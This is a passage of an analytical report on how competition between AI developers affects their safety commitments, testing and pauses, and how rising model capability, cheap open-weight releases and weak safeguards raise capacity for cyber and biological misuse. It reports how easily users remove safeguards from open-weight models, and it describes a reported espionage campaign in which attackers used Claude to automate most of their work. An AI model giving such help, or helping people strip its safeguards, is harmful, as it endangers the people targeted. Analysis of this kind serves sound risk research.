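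Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypotheses that people would choose Safe more often when the risk was higher and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe almost equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of risk preferences did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

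The central findings come from exploratory analyses done after these null results. The clearest is that players tended to follow their opponent. For a level player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same estimates imply that a larger lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely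 to choose it later, which may reflect their character more than the race.

Players who copy each other create a reinforcing loop, but these estimates imply a weak one. If one player's Unsafe choice raises the other's chance of choosing Unsafe by 15 percentage points, and the other's choice has the same effect in return, the gain around the loop is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.02. Falling behind would add to this, because a half-step deficit lasts until the player makes it up, but not enough to bring the gain near 1. The prize explains the frequent Unsafe choices in this game better than mutual imitation does.

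The loop gain is also less certain than it appears. Both players' choices depend on the whole history of the race, so the regression does not show that one choice caused the next. More importantly, the experiment cannot show how much competitive pressure raises risk-taking, because every pair competed under the same rules and no group played without a rival or for a smaller prize. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the models discussed above concern disasters that harm everyone.

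### When customers and liability reward safety

Competition can also reward safety if customers and courts make accidents costly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Such accidents cost the agency money through lost reputation or penalties. Both the agency and the provider can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

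A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Suppose two firms have the same costs and one cuts its cost per sale by 10% through safer AI. With illustrative values in Tsoy's profit formula, if their products are moderately similar, the safer firm's profit before the cost of the safety work rises by 28% and its rival's profit falls by 7%. If the products are close substitutes, the safer firm's profit rises by 40% and its rival's falls by 16%. Stronger competition makes safety more profitable in this example, and Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

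The desire to take business from rivals also drives companies in Gan's contest, but there it leads them to favor speed. The results differ because of who bears the consequences of harm and when. A company whose chatbot misleads a customer can lose that customer the same week, while one that wins a race by neglecting a remote danger may collect the prize long before anything goes wrong.

Even for ordinary accidents, the incentive to invest in safety weakens further up the supply chain. The AI model's provider may invest too little because other firms receive part of the benefit of its safety work. In an extension of Tsoy's model, making the provider liable for accidents does not greatly change this result. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a very strict one could reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

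Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risk. Liability also has a limit in a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

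## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

The race models predict that a developer will cut its precautions when a rival is close behind. Company records could test this only if they show why a company acted as well as what it did. The most direct evidence is a document in which a company changes a safety rule and cites competition as the reason. A shorter testing period is weaker evidence because it could have several causes, and two launches in the same week may be a coincidence.

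### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund call the revision the policy's most significant update yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

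Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

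This is direct evidence that rivalry changed a written rule, but Anthropic gave other reasons as well. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes the company's complaint that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of required controls were too rigid. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen".

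An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which by Anthropic's working definition could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
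| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument for safety | At least the same overall risk reduction as those competitors | Yes, until it achieves this |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The appendix requires no delay in that case. The leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues behaves similarly, since it can be completely safe only when its lead is large enough. But the appendix also allows Anthropic to improve its precautions in response to a rival's better ones, so the same rule could raise or lower safety. The appendix was still listed in the contents of Anthropic's *Responsible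 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguard requirements depend on what its rivals do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

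The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds, because loosening OpenAI's safeguards adds little harm if people whom its model refuses can get the same help from a rival's model. Suppose the rival's safeguards rate 40 and OpenAI's rate 90 on an invented scale from 0 to 100. The clause could then allow OpenAI to go down to 41, and any other developer with the same clause could follow, so the least careful company would set the level for everyone. If that company later improved to 70, OpenAI would have to return to at least 71 to remain more protective.

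Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework as a whole is not "much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance.

It is unclear whether the clause will survive OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. Some safeguards would remain either way, because a company can't drop a legal duty when a rival ignores it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union.

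Both companies therefore planned for the possibility that rivalry would weaken their precautions. But we cannot tell from a conditional promise how much safety work anyone has skipped. OpenAI's clause would make that easier to find out, because the company would have to announce publicly that it was using it.

### Testing time and release dates

There is much less evidence about companies' conduct. When OpenAI published its framework in 2025, The Decoder mentioned recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This account is second-hand and doesn't specify how much shorter the reviews became.

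OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests for every covered model and adds slower expert studies when more evidence is needed. A review could therefore be shorter because automation got faster or because expert studies were skipped. Even if the exact number of hours were known, telling which happened would require a record of what the testers did.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. If so, the longer interval could have improved the assessments, and an outsider could easily misread the change as a concession to competition.

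Developers have a reason to hurry. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a model earns back much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If this period lasts four months, income is steady, and rivals keep to their schedules, each week of delay costs about 6% of the income from those months. This gives managers a motive to shorten testing, though it does not prove that any have done so.

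A launch soon after a rival's is also weak evidence of competitive pressure unless such launches happen more often than chance would predict. If a company's rivals together release 20 models a year on random dates, about a third of its own launches will come within a week after one of theirs. With 40 rival releases, more than half will. Companies that time launches around trade fairs or the end of the financial quarter would release models close together even more often.

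Frequent releases do not necessarily mean less testing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemical post and a weak source, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, or about one every 11 days. But related models can share much of their safety work, and OpenAI's framework explicitly allows reusing safeguards from one release to the next.

Matching dates alone don't show whether one company reacted to another, either for announcements about caution or for model launches. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing down AI development, and OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards. One company may have heard of the other's plans, or both may have been responding to the same political debate. If managers brought a launch forward by two weeks the day after a rival's announcement,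 that would be much stronger evidence of a reaction, but outsiders rarely learn the original date.

### Slowing down with rivals close behind

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This is roughly the opposite of what the race models predict. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its trained parameters. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

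Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company had paused model launches and given outside evaluators employee-like access, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

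The competition appendix probably did not require any of this, because Anthropic had no large lead by Amodei's account, and it would have been hard to show that every competitor had strong safety measures. If the February wording still applied, Anthropic was more careful than its rule required. A weaker promise is therefore poor evidence of weaker safety effort, at least over the first nine months.

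OpenAI also reports burdensome precautions, many of them taken after security incidents. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. In September, OpenAI made an emergency halt to the training of its most capable models that lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

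The table gives a rough idea of what the more measurable steps could cost in speed.

| Step | Published size | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | About 3.3 points on its capability index, at 28.8 points a year |
| Anthropic's transfer of staff | More than 100 people | 20% of a technical staff of 500, but only 3% of 3,000 |
| Anthropic's wait before research use | 14 days | A lead grows at most 7% more slowly |
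| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% more compute | The same chips do about 17% less work |

The first figure assumes that progress stops completely for six weeks, which overstates the loss because researchers can use the time for other work. The third uses Burtsev's formula with his half-year delay. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker. By the same formula, a 90-day wait would slow the growth of a lead by a third.

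These steps show that companies can be cautious despite having close rivals, but not that rivalry has no effect, because nobody knows how long Anthropic would have waited without competitors. The year also brought serious incidents and more political attention, which could have increased safety effort by more than rivalry reduced it. The table is also a biased sample. All its sizes are for steps towards caution, because companies like to announce their sacrifices but do not announce the tests they skip.

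Both companies have also tried to get others to slow down. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and check its safety practices. This is a small example of rivals encouraging each other's caution. But the pledge required little of OpenAI when Altman made it, and its value depends on whether the evaluators get full access.

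In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value means a better model. On OpenAI's internal data, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, and a later model that began solving open mathematics problems had about 0.76. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at around 0.7.

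OpenAI published its own perplexity values first, although Pachocki acknowledged that this shows competitors where the company stands. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such information can make racing more dangerous. A binding limit on perplexity could outweigh that danger, but no other developer was reported to have agreed to one. Pachocki also acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning improves a model without lowering its perplexity, so companies could comply with a limit and still race.

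These appeals for joint action are weak evidence that rivalry matters, because a company would have less need for others to join it if slowing down alone did not put it at a disadvantage. But neither company wants to end competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. American agreements would also leave out Chinese developers, who Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, and a six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead.

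It is too early to know whether Anthropic's restraint will slow its rivals. Google's releases up to 18 November came before Amodei announced the delay, so they were not a response to it. OpenAI had been publicly pausing work since August, and Google evidently kept releasing models after that, though it may have tested them more carefully than it otherwise would have.

### Whether warnings of danger are good for business

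Critics suspect that leading companies warn about AI partly because the resulting rules would protect them. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that complex rules favor companies with many lawyers and let incumbents shut out newcomers. Warnings can also serve as advertising, because a chief executive who worries that his models may soon build their own successors is also telling investors how powerful those models are.

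AI companies can benefit from a slowdown in other ways. Siddiqui reports that while Altman was discussing a pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Anthropic supports export controls and action against distillation so that democracies can gain a "commanding lead" over China by 2028. It presents this as a way to avoid a destabilising race, but the measures would also hold back competitors that sell cheaper models.

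Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. In Gan's model, a company loses about 3.8% of its expected payoff if it alone arrives six weeks later. Investors may have bid the shares up because they expected rivals to slow down too, or because they thought a reputation for safety attracts customers. The rise could also have had nothing to do with the delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and one day's price change isn't enough to separate the effect of the essay from that of other news.

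Amodei's proposals only partly fit the suspicion. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leader while followers catch up. A leader that wanted only protection would ask for audits without a waiting period, whereas Amodei asks for both. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Still, a company that expected to fall behind would benefit from a waiting period, so proposing one does not prove selflessness.

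A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. When estimating the feedback, a company's motive for caution matters mainly because it affects how long the caution will last. A company will probably keep paying for safety as competition increases if safety attracts customers and investors, but it may stop after a bad quarter if safety only costs money.

### How large an effect the record supports

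The companies' written rules are evidence that safety commitments weaken as competitive pressure rises. The public evidence doesn't establish how much actual safety effort changes. It is consistent with an elasticity of zero and with the −1 that follows from the simplest range of Armstrong and colleagues' model. A modest negative effect seems more likely than none, because two leading companies considered it plausible enough to write into their policies. The evidence of caution in late 2026 makes a very large effect less likely, unless that year's incidents explain most of the caution.

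Three kinds of company data would narrow this range:

- **Testing hours.** For each release, companies would record how long employees and outsiders tested the model, which tests they completed, and which problems they left unresolved.
- **Staff shares.** Monthly totals for safety and capability teams would show whether moving 100 people was a large change, and whether they later moved back.
- **Dated release decisions.** The record would include the original launch date, every change to it, the reason given at the time, and the day managers learned of a rival's plans.

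OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage of development, which should already create some of these records. Embedded evaluators could collect the rest without publishing commercial secrets.

With such data, researchers could compare testing time for releases when a rival's launch was unexpectedly close with testing time for other releases. They would have to exclude periods just after a major incident, when every company might test more. They would still need many releases to detect small cuts in testing time. If testing time normally varies by about 30% between releases, a comparison with 20 releases in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a cut of about 27%. Detecting a 10% cut with the same probability would take about 140 releases in each group, so the companies would have to pool their records.

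## How capability and access to compute become capacity for misuse

A developer's precautions apply only to the models it controls. Once a rival publishes a similar model for anyone to download, the developer's tests and monitoring no longer determine who can use that capability. How much AI capability increases the capacity for misuse therefore depends on a series of steps, several of which happen outside the leading companies.

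### Why a weak step limits the whole chain

Somebody first has to build a sufficiently capable model. A person who wants to misuse it then has to obtain it, pay to run it, get past its safeguards, turn its help into a working attack and overcome the target's defences. A simple formula for the expected number of successful attacks is

$$H = N \cdot a \cdot s \cdot u \cdot d$$

- $N$ is the number of people who intend serious harm.
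- $a$ is the share of them who can obtain and afford a capable enough model.
- $s$ is the chance that the safeguards fail.
- $u$ is the chance that the person succeeds, with the model's help, against an undefended target.
- $d$ is the chance that the defences fail.

Misuse capacity leaves out intent ($N$), but includes all the other factors, which better AI can change. Because the factors are multiplied together, their elasticities add. If 1% more capability raised $a$ by 0.3% and $u$ by 0.4%, left $s$ unchanged and lowered $d$ by 0.2%, the number of attacks would rise by about 0.5%.

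These elasticities can't stay constant for long, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose an attack consists of four tasks, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first three and a 4% chance of completing the last. The chance of completing all four is 0.5%. If AI made success on the first three certain, this would rise to 4%, an eightfold increase. After that, only help with the last task could raise it further.

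### What the best models can do

Leading models already have much of the relevant knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models first matched experts with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and later exceeded that level by up to 60%. In 2025, models also began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

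AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures cyber skill by the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research group Lyptus Research found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

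A doubling of cyber task length every 4.7 months is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. If leading models gained about 15 ECI points a year over the same period, each point corresponded to cyber tasks about 12% longer. This gives an elasticity of roughly 0.12 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use. The elasticity relates two measures of what models can do, so it covers only the first step from capability to capacity for misuse.

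Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the 4.7-month trend. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI cannot yet tell whether these models began a faster trend. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time, so the suite is too easy to measure the model's limit.

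Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding new weaknesses, because earlier models were already good at finding them.

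### How soon others have the same capability

The usual measure of how AI capabilities spread is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that this lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026. For cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

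The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and found that its general capabilities resembled those of a closed model from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities those of one from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The table compares these estimates. CAISI's lags are the gaps between the models' release dates.

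| Source | Capability and models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, open models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber, open models of early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

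All of these estimated lags are shorter than a year. CAISI finds a shorter lag in cyber skills than in general capability, while Epoch AI finds a longer one. AISI's estimates suggest that the cyber lag has shortened, but Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, from October 2026, does not continue that trend.

A lag measured in months can also understate the gap in capability. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post also notes a bias in the other direction, since testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance.

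If the length of tasks that models can reliably do doubles every 4.7 months, and open models lag closed ones by 4 months, the best closed model can do tasks 2<sup>4/4.7</sup>, or about 1.8, times as long as the best open model can. With a lag of 7 months, the ratio is about 2.8. So when the best open model can reliably do a one-hour task, the best closed model can do one that takes 1.8 to 2.8 hours.

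The gap is wider for models that exceeded the trend. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026. Mythos Preview appeared two months after that closed model and was about 7 months ahead of trend, which puts GLM-5.2 about 9 months of normal progress behind Mythos Preview. At AISI's doubling time, this is a factor of 3.8, with a range of 2.1 to 9 over Epoch AI's interval. The calculation is approximate because it mixes two indices, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

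As long as open models trail the leading models by a constant lag, both improve at the same rate. The elasticity for this step is then 1, with a delay of perhaps half a year. A shrinking lag adds a one-time gain. If the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5, open models could do tasks about 45% longer than they otherwise could at that date.

### What it costs to run

Someone who downloads a model still needs computing power to run it. AISI puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A person with $10,000 could pay for about 118 runs with Claude, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. At these prices, computing power hardly limits a single attempt but still limits how many one person can make.

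Estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while the Claude model it matched, released four months earlier, cost $15.17, or 2.5 times as much. V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for a Claude model five months older, a 45-fold difference. Epoch AI describes the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

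If these declines continued for a year, the price would fall about 15-fold by the GLM-5.2 comparison and about 9,000-fold by the V4-Pro comparison. The 9,000-fold figure is not a plausible forecast. List prices include profit margins and any discounts offered to win customers, so a low price does not necessarily mean that the model has become much more efficient to run. The tasks that both models always solve are also the easier ones. On AISI's long simulated attacks, V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model released seven months earlier and was well below the frontier at the time.

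More computing power can increase what a given model achieves. The Decoder reports that in Lyptus Research's tests, a fivefold increase in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) raised the length of tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could do from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. The elasticity of task length with respect to this compute is ln 3.4 / ln 5, or about 0.76. This estimate is probably too high, because *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* says the larger budget was given only for tasks the model had failed, and the model might have completed some of those on a second try even without more tokens. More tokens don't always help. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled.

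Access to compute therefore affects misuse differently at each stage. A cap on training compute would delay new dangerous abilities, but could not take back a model that people have already downloaded. Limits on renting chips would make it harder to run a campaign of thousands of attempts, but not to make one attempt for $46. Epoch AI finds that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less earlier, so someone willing to wait that long may not need to rent chips.

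### How well safeguards hold

A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It can't enforce any of these measures once the trained parameters are public. The model may still refuse requests because its developer trained it to, but users with the parameters can often undo that training. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open models.

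CAISI found that GLM-5.2 assists with developing cyber exploits and blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. It also found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but stressed that anyone running the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen users of Russian-language forums discuss how easily the model could be used for hacking.

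Safeguards on closed models can fail too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses from mid-2025 models. The participants were answering test questions, so the figure does not show how often a model would help someone who openly described a plan to hurt people.

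Someone looking for dangerous help can choose whichever model works best. If a closed model refuses, a capable enough open one may do. Good safeguards on closed models therefore protect mainly against misuse of abilities that open models do not yet have. If open models lag by half a year, that protection lasts about half a year for each new ability. OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards could shorten this period for its own models, because a rival's dangerous open release might let OpenAI relax them.

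### How much a novice gains

The largest laboratory trial so far found that AI models gave novices little benefit. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

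The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no reason to think that AI makes novices worse, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would reliably detect only at least a threefold rise, to about 20%, and detecting a doubling would take about 250 people in each group.

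Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the interval makes a very large gain from mid-2025 models unlikely.

The results also illustrate how one hard step can cancel gains elsewhere. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 points tracked. The exception was completing molecular cloning, a core task that involves joining pieces of DNA, for which the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. But because more than half of the people without AI also succeeded, this step was not what stopped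 most of them.

The gain was much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult questions and design problems in biology, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Most of the tests had only ten participants with no scientific background, who alternated between working with and without AI.

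Both results can be right, because knowing an answer is only part of laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show what to do with one's hands. Over the weeks, novices with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Asking people how much they would gain from AI could therefore badly overstate its effect on this step.

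Models have improved since. OpenAI's o3, which Zhang and colleagues used, scores 147 on the ECI. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the same month, scores 152. If biology skills have kept pace with the general score, anyone can now download a model that gives help at least as good as those novices had.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR (2026) notes that studies of such depth often don't fit into commercial release cycles. Anthropic ran a smaller test for the Mythos Preview system card. Biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with AI than with the internet alone, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. Experts may be the more worrying group because they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

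Turning the figure of 1.4 into an elasticity would require a second trial with a better model. If the gain per task rose from 1.4 to 2 times while the models gained 11 ECI points, success would have risen by about 3% per point. But with intervals as wide as the present ones, researchers could not distinguish that increase from zero.

### Intent and reported cases

Very little is known about how many people want to cause mass harm. Hendrycks and colleagues count 30,000 people as able to create new pathogens. If one in a million of them wanted to cause mass harm, the expected number of people with both the ability and the intent would be 0.03. In a group a hundred times larger, it would be three. Both figures are proportional to the assumed rate, which nobody has measured. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters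 associated a fivefold gain in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Cybercrime differs from biological misuse because many people already do it for money. They don't need a laboratory, and they lose little when an attempt fails. They are short of skill and time, and AI supplies both. For the same increase in capability, misuse should therefore grow sooner and more steadily in cyberattacks than in biology.

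Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a secondary source, reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work.

Such reports prove that misuse happens, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because companies can count only the misuse they detect. Suppose 100 groups misuse a company's models every year. If the company catches 20 of them one year and 40 the next because its detection has improved, its reports will show twice as much misuse even though the actual amount stayed the same.

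Reported misuse can also fall while actual misuse rises, because a company cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. If 100 groups misuse a company's models and it catches half of them, it reports 50. If 60 of those groups then switched to open-weight models and 100 new groups joined them there, the total number of groups would double to 200, but the company would catch and report only 20 of the 40 still using its models.

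Comparing two independent lists of cases could reduce the problem. If a developer identified 40 groups, security firms investigating attacks identified 30, and six were on both lists, the developer would have caught a fifth of the groups the firms found. If it caught the same share of all groups, there would be about 200 in total. But careless groups are more likely to be on both lists, so the true number would probably be higher. Developers and security firms would also have to share names that they usually keep confidential.

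The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence too. Sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on many tests and that its release had not led to a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that this comparison relied partly on an early version of Mythos Preview and on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Attackers also need time to learn how to use a new tool, just as companies do.

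### How rivalry spreads capability

Competition affects this chain mainly through access. A company behind the leaders can attract users by giving its model away or charging very little. Either choice makes commercial sense, but it also makes the model available to people the leaders would turn away.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai instead held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, then published them. At AISI's doubling time, task length grows by about 7% in two weeks. The delay may have helped those partners deal with particular flaws, but it gave everyone else little time to prepare.

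Copying a model by training on its outputs, known as distillation, could matter as much as open release. Epoch AI mentions distillation and talent as ways Chinese and open-model companies might compete with the leaders. How far these companies lag behind doesn't by itself show how much of their progress comes from copying, but that share greatly affects what restraint by the leaders can achieve.

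If followers depend entirely on copying the leader, a six-week delay to the leader's next model delays them by six weeks too, and dangerous abilities spread later. If they rely only on their own research, they stay on schedule. A five-month lag then shrinks to about three and a half months, and defenders lose some of the time they would have had with the better model. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these cases.

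A short lag also increases competitive pressure. If cheap open models arrive sooner, the leader has less time to earn back the cost of a model and more reason to release the next one quickly. The leader's progress then gives followers something new to match or copy, which completes a reinforcing loop. Each cycle raises misuse capacity, even if no company intends it.

### What defenders gain

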